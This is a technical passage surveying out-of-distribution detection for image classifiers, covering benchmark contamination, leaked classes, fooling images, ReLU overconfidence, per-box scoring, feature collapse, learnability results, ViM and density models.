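All these scores are reliable only if the images counted as novel contain no objects from the familiar classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common collections. They found objects from ImageNet's familiar classes in 59.5% of the images from Places (a collection of scenes), 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants.

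Some novel categories overlap with familiar ones, such as "hayfield" with ImageNet's "hay". Other images contain a familiar object, such as the zebra that often appears in photographs labelled "striped". Such images penalise better networks. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and gave a confident answer. The benchmark counted this as an error, while the weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and got credit for detecting novelty.

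Removing these images lowered the measured error rates substantially, in some cases by more than half. Bitterwolf and colleagues measure error with FPR95, the share of supposedly novel images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are accepted. The Mahalanobis score benefited more from the cleaning than the softmax score did, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between them.

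Contamination on this scale limits what SSB-hard can measure. If 41.6% of its images scored like ordinary familiar ones, a detector that separated all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of only about 79. RMDS with PLUS reaches 74.94 on ViT-B/16, which is not far below that, and it reaches 88.00 on NINCO. Some of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection therefore probably comes from mislabelled images.

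A score above such a ceiling is also suspicious. OpenOOD leaves out four categories of Textures, but about 20% of the remaining images still contain familiar objects, which would put the ceiling at about 90. On ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score with rescaled features reaches 98.34, so it must rate many pictures of familiar objects as novel, perhaps because they are close-ups.

Hassan and colleagues criticise OpenOOD for omitting those four categories and Places, which they consider difficult tests. But the four categories are bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled, and ImageNet has classes for bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from labelling images as novel when they may show things from ImageNet classes. Their stronger criticism is that OpenOOD tunes detectors on some novel images, which a designer may not have.

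Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid contamination. They chose 64 classes that no ImageNet definition covers and inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of what to look for. They discarded all doubtful cases and any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible. The 64 classes are not a random sample of what a deployed system might meet, because no list of such things exists to sample from.

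They also made simple synthetic images, some of which imitate camera faults. Many detectors failed to flag these images, particularly some that did well on natural photographs.

### A leaked class

Contamination can also affect the data a detector uses as its reference for what is familiar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes a detector that records how a network's representation of a document changes when parts of the network are switched off, and flags documents whose changes are unlike those of the training documents. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, which is worse than guessing.

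The network had trained on memos, the supposedly novel class, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911. The Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937 and the nearest-neighbour score from 0.634 to 0.924.

Balachandran turned this into a test for leaks. A leak is likely if a simple classifier with access to the labels separates the "novel" class almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) while the best ordinary detector stays below 0.65. The test found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean set-ups. Of 24 standard pairings of familiar and novel image sets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which are hard to separate but not leaked. These were small-image benchmarks, so the result doesn't rule out leaks in tests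 based on ImageNet.

For the 20 deliberate leaks, Balachandran also left the network unchanged and removed the leaked class only from the detector's reference data. The best detector's AUROC rose from between 0.25 and 0.78 with the leak to between 0.81 and 1.00. The detectors now rated these classes as novel, although the network had trained on all of them and could have features for them. A distance-based score measures novelty relative to its reference data, so a high novelty rating does not imply that the network lacks features for the input.

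## Novel inputs that strongly activate learned features

A detector that looks for missing activation will accept a novel input that activates the learned features as strongly as a familiar one does. Every such input is a counterexample to premise 2. A novel object may share parts with a known class, or a familiar object beside it may supply the activation. An input may have unusually large values, which can make the network's responses larger too. Someone may also have designed an image to excite particular features.

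### Shared parts

When a classifier assigns a novel image to a known class, the image usually has some of the features the network uses to recognise that class. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, measured this overlap. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on the summary vector that the transformer ViT-B/16 produces for each ImageNet training image. The autoencoder has 7,680 features, 128 of which are active for any given image. They define a class's core features as the 5% with the highest average activation on its training images. Classes share almost no core features unless they are closely related, as breeds of cat are.

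Oh and colleagues then looked at the iNaturalist plants that the classifier had labelled "plantpot". These images clearly activated the core features of the plantpot class, though less strongly than real plantpot images did. They hardly activated those of rosehip, an unrelated class. The same pattern held on average across all the classes.

Some of those plants may have been in pots, in which case the network was responding to a familiar object. But the supplement to *Sparsity as a Key* reports the same pattern for NINCO, whose creators discarded every image in which they saw an ImageNet object. Novel NINCO images labelled "barracouta", a kind of fish, activated that class's core features and hardly any of the eel's. Familiar objects in the images therefore can't be the whole explanation. The plants count as far-OOD, so Oh and colleagues go too far in describing far-OOD images as failing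 to activate core features.

The novel images did differ from real members of the class in how their activation was spread across dictionary entries. Oh and colleagues define a class activation profile as each entry's average activation over the class's training images. With entries sorted from highest to lowest average, the activations of familiar images start high and fall quickly, while those of novel images assigned to the same class start lower and fall more slowly. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a similar flattening in the logits.

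Their detector turns the flatter profile into a score:

1. The classifier predicts a class, and the software selects the 15% of entries with the highest averages in that class's profile.
2. It divides the image's activation on each of these entries by their total, giving a list of shares P. It does the same with the class's averages, giving Q.
3. It computes the divergence, which is the sum of P log(P/Q) over the selected entries. The result is 0 if the shares match exactly, and higher values indicate novelty.

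Suppose a class has three core features with average activations of 6, 3 and 1, so Q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A novel image with activations of 2, 2 and 1 has a flatter profile, with shares of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and a divergence of 0.09. Another novel image activates every feature at half the usual strength, with 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Its shares equal Q, so its divergence is 0 and it looks familiar, because the score ignores the overall strength of the activations.

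The difference in profile recovers much of the signal for far-OOD images. On ViT-B/16, the divergence score had an AUROC of 92.78 for these images, compared with 83.54 for the maximum logit. It also did better on near-OOD images, at 78.98 compared with 68.30, but still made many errors. Oh and colleagues report an FPR95 of 24.8% for far-OOD images, 65.2% for near-OOD images and 82.4% for SSB-hard alone. They define FPR95 as the share of novel images accepted, but OpenOOD's software, which they used for most of the competing detectors, probably calculates the share of familiar images flagged. Under either definition, the near-OOD error rate is too high for the score to be a dependable warning.

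This score has difficulty with unknown classes closely related to known ones because their profiles can be similar. In the supplement, the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky are known classes with very similar profiles, and an unknown breed of sled dog would probably resemble both. The dictionary also improves accuracy very little, since RMDS, which needs no autoencoder, did about as well on both groups.

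Oh and colleagues also compared images with the class profile by Euclidean distance, which takes activation strength into account. This lowered the AUROC to 76.83 on near-OOD images and 90.87 on far-OOD images. The two measures also differ in other ways, but the result doesn't suggest that the weakness of the activations adds much when a detector already uses their proportions.

### Unbounded response

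In a ReLU network, units replace negative totals with zero, but nothing limits how large a positive response can become. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input eventually drives the top probability towards 1. The argument has four steps:

1. As long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off, the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a, with fixed V and a. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.
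2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there.
3. In that last region, the logit for class k is α(v·x) + a, where v is the row of V for class k and a is that class's constant. Each logit now changes at a steady rate as α grows.
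4. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

The proof assumes that no two classes have identical rows of V within a region, and identical rows are very unlikely in a trained network. For example, suppose a network takes one number x as input and has two classes with logits 3x and x, and that familiar inputs lie near x = 1.

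| Input | Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 3 | 3.13 |
| x = 10 | (30, 10) | 0.999999998 | 30 | 30.00 |

The novel input at x = 10 scores as more familiar than the familiar one on all three measures. Using the energy instead of the maximum logit makes almost no difference. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, as all features grow by the same factor, the maximum logit comes to make up almost all of the energy score, provided this logit is positive and the classifier has no constant terms. In the table, the maximum logit's share rises from 96% to nearly 100%.

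The theorem guarantees a high probability but not a high maximum logit. If the logits were −x and −3x, the probabilities would be the same as in the table, but the maximum logit would fall from −1 at x = 1 to −10 at x = 10, so a detector that used the maximum logit would flag the larger input. Whether a score based on the amount of activation fails therefore depends on the direction in which the input grows. A Mahalanobis score that measured distance in x would also flag x = 10, which is far from the familiar values near 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the problem still occurs at a larger α.

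Some other kinds of network behave as premise 2 requires. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond more strongly the closer an input is to a stored example, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the training data. If a unit's response is e raised to minus the squared distance, it is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3, so an input far from every stored example barely activates any unit. Whether activation weakens with distance therefore depends on how a network computes its features, and ReLU networks don't guarantee that it will.

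Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To test what happens within that limit, they scaled up each image of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut every pixel value back to the permitted range. Networks trained on four sets of small images still had confidence above 95% on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which pushes about 88% of the values in such noise to the maximum. The result is a valid input that looks like a bright field with scattered specks.

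Another way to address this problem is to normalise the features. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each input, bounds the logits. Batch normalisation does not, because it rescales activity using statistics from the training data, so a very unusual input can still produce very large values. Transformers such as ViT-B/16 use layer normalisation, while ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation.

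Rashid and colleagues also propose adding a "none of these" class whose logit grows faster than the others. This logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights, plus a constant. In the example above, let x itself be the only feature and let the extra logit be x² − 5. At x = 1 the extra logit is −4, below the highest known-class logit of 3, so the network chooses a known class. At x = 10 the extra logit is 95, above the highest known-class logit of 30, so the network rejects the input. This method treats excessive activation as a sign of novelty, the reverse of the rule that premise 2 supports. It doesn't replace a check for weak activation, because at x = 0 the extra logit is −5 and both known classes have logits of 0, so the network doesn't reject the input. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on a separate collection of novel images.

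These replies rule out unlimited growth, but premise 2 fails as soon as a novel input activates features as strongly as an ordinary familiar one does. ViT-B/16 has bounded logits, yet handwritten digits give it about as much total evidence for the known classes as photographs do. The theorem still shows that designers have to test for low activation on unfamiliar inputs or build it in. Kang and colleagues observed that activity shrinks on rotated and noisy images, but it may not shrink on other kinds of unusual input.

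### Images designed to excite features

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration of confident error on meaningless inputs. It describes a program that searched for images a trained classifier would assign to a class with high confidence. The program kept the best image found so far for each class, randomly changed copies of it, and kept any copy that raised the network's confidence. One version changed pixels independently, which produced images like television static. Another changed a formula that set each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

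The search took two networks as targets, one trained on handwritten digits and the other, AlexNet, on ImageNet.

| Network | Type of image | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Static | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Static | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 88.11% |

Static was much less effective against the ImageNet network, although the search still found images for 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence. People could not recognise the objects in most of the images, but many of the patterned ones made some sense once the viewer knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, without assembling them into an object.

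Many patterns repeated the same element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, confidence often dropped slightly. The extra copies had therefore added to the evidence for the class, even though a real remote control, for example, has a limited number of buttons. This is consistent with the images strongly activating learned features. However, a confidence of 99.99% shows only that the top logit was at least 9.2 above every other logit. Nguyen and colleagues did not report the logits, so we can't tell from their results how many of these images a maximum-logit detector would have accepted.

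Checking images with a second network offers partial protection. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting points. The second network gave about 64% of the patterned images the same label as the first, but both were at least 99% confident in only about 6% of cases. When the search used the average confidence of three networks with different designs, it still found images for 231 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%.

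Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the images to the training data as a separate "fooling" class. For the ImageNet network, this reduced the median confidence of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. It did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds of retraining. But the retrained ImageNet network also assigned to the fooling class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula. It had learned the generator's style, which is a poor way to detect unfamiliar objects.

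Hein and colleagues later showed that better training can largely remove this weakness for noise. They searched for small changes to noise images that would raise a network's confidence. Ordinary networks had a mean confidence of about 100% on the altered noise and were more confident on it than on almost all the familiar images. They then trained new networks to assign equal probability to every class for noise images, including the most misleading altered noise that a search could find during training. Mean confidence on newly altered noise fell to between 10% and 16% for networks with ten classes, where an even split would give 10%. Training on unaltered noise alone failed on three of the four image sets.

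The improvement carried over to some natural images but not to others. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. For the objects and animals of CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, it fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. Preventing strong responses to noise did not improve detection of these similar images, which a classifier is more likely to receive in use.

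A random novel input is unlikely to resemble these images, so they matter most where someone has a reason to deceive the system. That person could add familiar features to an unknown object or its surroundings so that it passes as known, or hide the familiar features of known objects to cause false alarms. An error rate measured on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of how often either tactic would succeed.

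### Familiar and novel objects in one scene

A familiar object can keep a detector from noticing a novel one, even in an unmanipulated image. Suppose a photograph of a known jet has a maximum logit of 10 and a photograph of an unknown aircraft has one of 4. If a photograph shows both aircraft side by side, the maximum logit may stay close to 10, in which case a detector with a threshold of 7 will accept it. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this failure because the jet still activates the features whose absence would have signaled novelty. A distance-based score might flag the mixture as unusual, but it might also flag a photograph of two known aircraft.

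One remedy is to score each object separately. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns a class to every box. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, add a familiarity score for each box, which they call PLUM. It works with an existing object detector and needs no further training or examples of novel objects:

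1. Average the features inside the box, taken from the last general-purpose stage of the network, before the layers that serve only the known classes. Rescale the result to length one.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean and put a minus sign in front.
3. Correct this score for the exact size of the box, then rank it among the scores of known objects whose boxes are of similar size and also touch, or also do not touch, the edge of the image.

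A rank of 0.05 means that about 5% of comparable boxes around known objects score as low or lower. In one example, the object detector labelled a giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe's box a rank of 0.002 and a real horse's box a rank of 0.92, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag the giraffe and accept the horse.

Objects should be compared with similar ones because small or cut-off objects look unusual even when they are familiar. On BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, Lee, Park and Kang first tried a single threshold meant to flag 5% of known objects. The actual rate ranged from 0% in some groups of boxes to 36.6% in others. With PLUM, it stayed between 2.6% and 5.8%. This largely solves one problem with premise 1, which is that ordinary members of a class can produce weak or odd responses when part of the object is out of view.

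PLUM also separated novel objects from known ones well. The known objects came from BDD100K and the novel ones from two collections of everyday photographs, MS-COCO and OpenImages. PLUM's AUROC was 95.1 on MS-COCO and 97.5 on OpenImages, compared with 77.5 and 79.2 for the energy score on the same boxes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known objects, PLUM accepted 24.4% of the novel objects from MS-COCO and 13.9% of those from OpenImages. It still missed some novel objects closely related to known ones, including a zebra that looked much like a horse.

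These tests do not directly measure performance on mixed scenes. The benchmark's photographs of novel objects are supposed to contain no known ones, so a car should never appear next to an unfamiliar vehicle. Because the features inside a box carry some information from outside it, a familiar object nearby could affect the score. The known and novel objects also come from different sources. To check whether PLUM was responding to the style of the photographs, Lee, Park and Kang scored boxes that contained only background. On the driving data, the AUROC stayed within 6 points of chance, which suggests that most of the separation came from the objects. When the known objects came from PASCAL VOC and the novel ones from OpenImages, it reached 73.5, so part of the separation there came from the images themselves.

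A larger gap is that scoring each box cannot cover an object that has no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the same benchmark and found that a detector trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages photographs. AUROC and FPR95 exclude these photographs because they contribute no scores. In one example, the detector misses the camels, and the metrics count only a mistaken "car". The paper also found people and dining tables, both known classes, in photographs that should have contained only novel objects.

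A cleaner benchmark measured how often detectors found novel objects. Detectors were more likely to find objects that resembled known classes than objects that didn't, but also more likely to mistake them for known objects. Training encourages a detector to ignore everything outside its known classes, so an object that activates few known features can look like background. Premise 2 is then true of the object, but the system still gives no warning. The benchmark keeps known and novel objects in separate photographs, so it also doesn't test scenes that contain both.

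Open-set object detection addresses the missing boxes by training the detector to find unknown objects as a separate class. Lowering the confidence needed for a box is simpler, but it would also produce more boxes around shadows and patches of road. Either way, an operator needs to know both how many novel objects the system finds and how many of its boxes it scores correctly.

### Effects on the three kinds of novelty

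Shared parts mainly affect close relatives of known classes, such as the zebra that passes as a horse. They also affect new combinations of known features. For example, the features for a T-tail and for engines under the wing can both respond at full strength to the same unfamiliar aircraft. The divergence score can detect such a combination only if the combination changes the proportions among the predicted class's core features. Designed images take this further by repeating features or isolating them from the wholes in which they appear in real objects.

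Unbounded response can affect any kind of novelty because it depends on the input's size, not on what the input depicts. It causes the most trouble for properties that no feature captures. Noise contains no familiar object, but a ReLU network still responds to any overlap between the noise and the network's learned features, and scaling up the noise magnifies that response.

Mixed scenes also affect all three kinds, because the familiar object activates learned features regardless of what is next to it. Scoring each box separately stops the familiar object from hiding the novel one, but the novel object is still as hard to recognise as it would be alone. For example, an unknown aircraft with canards may get its own box and still match a known jet on every feature inside it.

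## What the learned features leave out, and attempts to measure it

If an aircraft with canards matches a known jet on every learned feature, the detector receives the same numbers for both, so changing the score or threshold cannot reveal the difference. Some methods therefore look for input that the learned features don't capture, rather than for features that don't respond.

### Inputs with the same encoding

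Let e(x) be the encoder's list of activations for an input x, and let the familiarity score be any function g of that list. A short proof shows what such a score cannot do:

1. Suppose a familiar input x and a novel input y have the same encoding, so e(x) = e(y).
2. Then g(e(x)) = g(e(y)), whatever g is.
3. Any threshold therefore accepts both inputs or flags both.

This holds for the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis score, and even a score fitted to labelled novel examples, but not for a score that also uses an earlier layer or the raw pixels.

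The argument also applies to groups of inputs, which matters because two photographs rarely produce exactly the same activations. Suppose the encodings of 20% of the novel inputs follow the same distribution as those of familiar inputs. Any score computed from the encodings then has an AUROC of 0.5 on that 20%. If it separates the other 80% perfectly, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is the highest possible.

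An encoder can be designed to avoid exact ties. A bi-Lipschitz encoder keeps the distance between any two encodings above one fixed positive multiple of the distance between their inputs and below another. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes that different inputs then always have different encodings. The upper limit alone does not guarantee this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) points out that an encoder satisfies it even if it gives every input the same encoding.

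*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested such designs and found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced the loss of features. But the lower limit only guarantees that the features of two inputs differ in proportion to how much the inputs differ. Canards cover few pixels, so a photograph of an aircraft with canards may differ less from a photograph of a known jet than two photographs of that jet differ from each other.

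### Why training discards features

Suppose a classifier separates two aircraft types using the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures the sweep of the wing and x₂ the size of the canards. No training aircraft has canards, so x₂ is always 0 and w₂ has no effect on the training errors. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which shrinks w₂ towards 0, so the classifier gives an aircraft with canards the same result as one without. Without the penalty, w₂ keeps its random starting value, and canards are as likely to shift the result towards one type as the other.

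Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a related result for an idealised learner that keeps as little information about its input as it can while still predicting the label. The result applies to single-domain data, where all the classes share a general appearance. For example, if every image is an X-ray, that fact does not help to tell one disease from another, so the learner discards it. They call this loss inevitable but acknowledge that real training may not compress its input so completely.

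Real networks can come close. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 on eight single-domain collections, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue. They measured the features' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but in six of the eight collections the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of training classes. For colon tissue, with six training classes, it was 5.2. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, whose classes vary much more internally.

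### Missing features and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. In a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

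Despite this result, the network's features may still have held some information that distinguishes dogs from cats. The Mahalanobis score is only one way to read the features, and a two-dimensional plot omits most of them. A stricter test is to train a classifier on the features of both groups and check whether it can separate the groups.

Li and colleagues ran this test on four networks trained on ImageNet. Their "oracle" is a linear classifier trained on labelled features of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector would not have. It still made errors on held-out images from the harder novel collections. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible and conclude that no feature-based method could avoid them. That conclusion is too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. The oracle's error is better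 understood as an estimate of how much the features leave out.

A detector can also fail when the features do contain the difference, if it has no information about which features matter. Suppose the features vary independently in 1,000 directions, and a certain kind of novel input differs from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one of those directions. A squared Mahalanobis distance over all 1,000 directions averages 1,000 for familiar inputs and 1,009 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of about 45 in both groups, so the AUROC is only about 0.56. A detector that used only the relevant direction would reach 0.97.

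To measure this second kind of error, Li and colleagues used both familiar and novel images to choose a smaller set of directions for the Mahalanobis score. Using the smaller set raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

The best directions differed for each novel collection. In the transformer ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other ImageNet classes, improved detection of those classes but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. This is their evidence that a designer cannot tell from familiar images alone which directions will matter.

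Giving the classifier an extra "other" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the other class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Scores based on logits can also mistake ambiguous images for novel ones. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating ImageNet-OOD from familiar photographs that had several correct labels. Their evidence of the opposite error, high confidence on novel images, is less clear because it relies partly on photographs of striped textures, which often show zebras, a familiar class.

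Li and colleagues conclude that existing detectors measure the wrong thing, because they measure unusual features or uncertain labels and not whether an input comes from a different distribution. A detector can still be useful if inputs from a different distribution usually have unusual features or uncertain labels, as many far-OOD images do. If a detector fails because the features don't capture how novel inputs differ, the designer needs another encoder or another source of information. If the features do capture the difference, the designer needs to know more about which novel inputs are likely to occur.

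### When detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when any algorithm could learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. It considers a set of possible situations, each with a familiar distribution, a novel distribution and the proportions of each. Detection is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with the available rules. The same rate of improvement must hold in every situation in the set.

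Overlap between the two distributions usually makes this impossible. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and novel inputs between 1 and 3. Rejecting everything between 1 and 2 loses half of the familiar inputs, and accepting it admits half of the novel ones. Accepting is better if novel inputs are rare, and rejecting is better if they are common. The training examples are all familiar, so they don't reveal which is the case. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable under three conditions:

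- The distributions overlap in at least one situation.
- The set includes every possible proportion of novel inputs.
- The available rules can achieve zero error on the familiar inputs alone and zero error on the novel inputs alone, though not necessarily with the same rule.

Ruling out overlap does not make detection learnable if the set still contains every pair of non-overlapping distributions and the rules have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension). This result assumes that each input is rejected by at least one rule, and that there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the training examples, and novel inputs could come from those gaps.

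Detection is learnable under stronger conditions. For sufficiently large fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result also assumes that the loss for rejecting a familiar input is at least as large as the loss for giving it the wrong known label. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are more than 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the theorem is of little practical use for working out how much training data a designer needs.

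A gap between novel and familiar inputs is more useful. A nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough data if every novel input lies more than some fixed distance from all the familiar ones, the input space is closed and bounded, and an algorithm can learn the familiar classes. Fang and colleagues treat this as a model of far-OOD detection. They leave open when detection is feasible for near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with familiar ones.

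A later paper by Fang, Li and colleagues, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on the proportions of familiar and novel examples. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the algorithm draw as many examples as each situation needs, with no limit fixed in advance. A fixed gap between the familiar and novel distributions is then enough for learnability. Ruling out overlap is still not enough by itself, but it is enough when either the familiar or the novel distributions have sufficiently smooth densities.

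As with open space risk, these guarantees apply only in the space the detector uses. X-rays and handwritten digits are far apart as images, but a classifier trained only on X-rays may place them close together.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. If it has trained only on familiar inputs, a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version may indicate novelty. For example, an autoencoder that has never trained on aircraft with canards may omit them when rebuilding an image of an aircraft that has them, and the missing pixels add to the difference.

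The same-encoding proof does not apply here, because the detector also uses the original pixels. If two aircraft have the same encoding, the autoencoder reconstructs them identically, but their reconstruction errors can still differ if only one of the originals has canards.

The method fails when the network can rebuild things it has never trained on. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy images. The model had trained on ImageNet, but it often restored pictures of textures accurately, and its training error was a very poor signal that the textures were new. The same signal worked reasonably well for iNaturalist. A network that has learned to rebuild edges and patterns can combine them into an unfamiliar image, just as a classifier can respond to a new combination of known features.

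Reconstruction error has the opposite problem. It counts every pixel, so a complicated background can add more to it than a pair of canards. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a general version of this problem. A method trained without labels is guaranteed to fail if what it learns is statistically independent of the labels that define the familiar classes. For example, a method that learned only about lighting could not detect a new aircraft type photographed in ordinary light.

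Another approach is to train the classifier itself to reconstruct its input, so that it has to keep more information. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* reports that this brought small gains on simple tasks, but some features that did not separate the classes still disappeared completely.

### The ViM residual

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, look for unexplained activity inside the classifier. As Bitterwolf and colleagues explain, the method assumes that the meaningful features of familiar images lie in a limited set of directions, called the principal space, and that novel images also produce activity outside it. ViM (virtual-logit matching) works as follows:

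1. Find the directions in which the features of the training images vary most. Bitterwolf and colleagues use 1,000 directions for networks with at least 2,048 features.
2. For a new image, remove the part of the feature vector that lies along these directions. The rest is the residual.
3. Multiply the residual's length by a constant α to get the logit of an extra "virtual" class. Over the training images, α makes the average virtual logit equal to the average maximum logit.
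4. Apply the softmax to all the logits. The probability of the virtual class is the novelty score.

Suppose the average maximum logit is 10 and the average residual length is 2, so α is 5. A typical familiar image with logits of (10, 2, 1) and a residual of 2 has a virtual logit of 10 and a score of 0.50. A novel image with logits of (8, 2, 1) and a residual of 3 has a virtual logit of 15 and a score of 0.999. The maximum logit falls only modestly between the two images, from 10 to 8.

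ViM therefore detects unusual activity but can miss a uniform lack of activity. If every activation of the familiar image halves and the classifier has no constant terms, the logits become (5, 1, 0.5) and the virtual logit becomes 5. The score is 0.49, almost the same as before.

The residual also depends only on the encoding, so the same-encoding proof applies to it. If the encoder does not respond to canards, they cannot add to the residual. In the single-domain tests, novel images nearly always had more activity outside the main directions on average than familiar ones, so some trace of novelty remained. But ViM performed no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50. Li and colleagues found that on vision transformers ViM improved little on the Mahalanobis score for ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes did worse. ViM, too, must choose its directions using familiar images alone.

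### Sparse-autoencoder error

The rebuilding error of a sparse autoencoder is another unexplained remainder. If it is large, the input may have activated something outside the dictionary.

The error can reveal a feature that the network has but the dictionary lacks, but not a property the network never responded to, because the error, like the ViM residual, depends only on the encoding.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the errors that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing a language model's activity. A linear function of the original activity could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

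These results suggest that the size of the error follows regular patterns in the network's activity. Some kinds of text may produce large errors even if they are common in the training data. Engels and colleagues did not test novelty detection, and a predictable error could still be higher for novel inputs. A designer would have to compare an input's error with the errors of similar familiar inputs before treating a high value as a warning.

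### Density models

A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, but flagging low-density inputs as novel can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

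One of the models was Glow, which converts images into simple random noise through reversible steps, so no two images share an encoding. Glow still had the problem, so distinct encodings don't guarantee good detection. For one version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the problem would persist whatever values the model learned. They suggest that the models capture low-level pixel statistics more than image content.

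A novel image can have a higher density under a model than familiar ones. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared values. This sum is about 3,072 for a typical image and 0 for a flat image of average colour. The flat image's log density is therefore about 1,536 higher, even though the model would almost never generate such an image.

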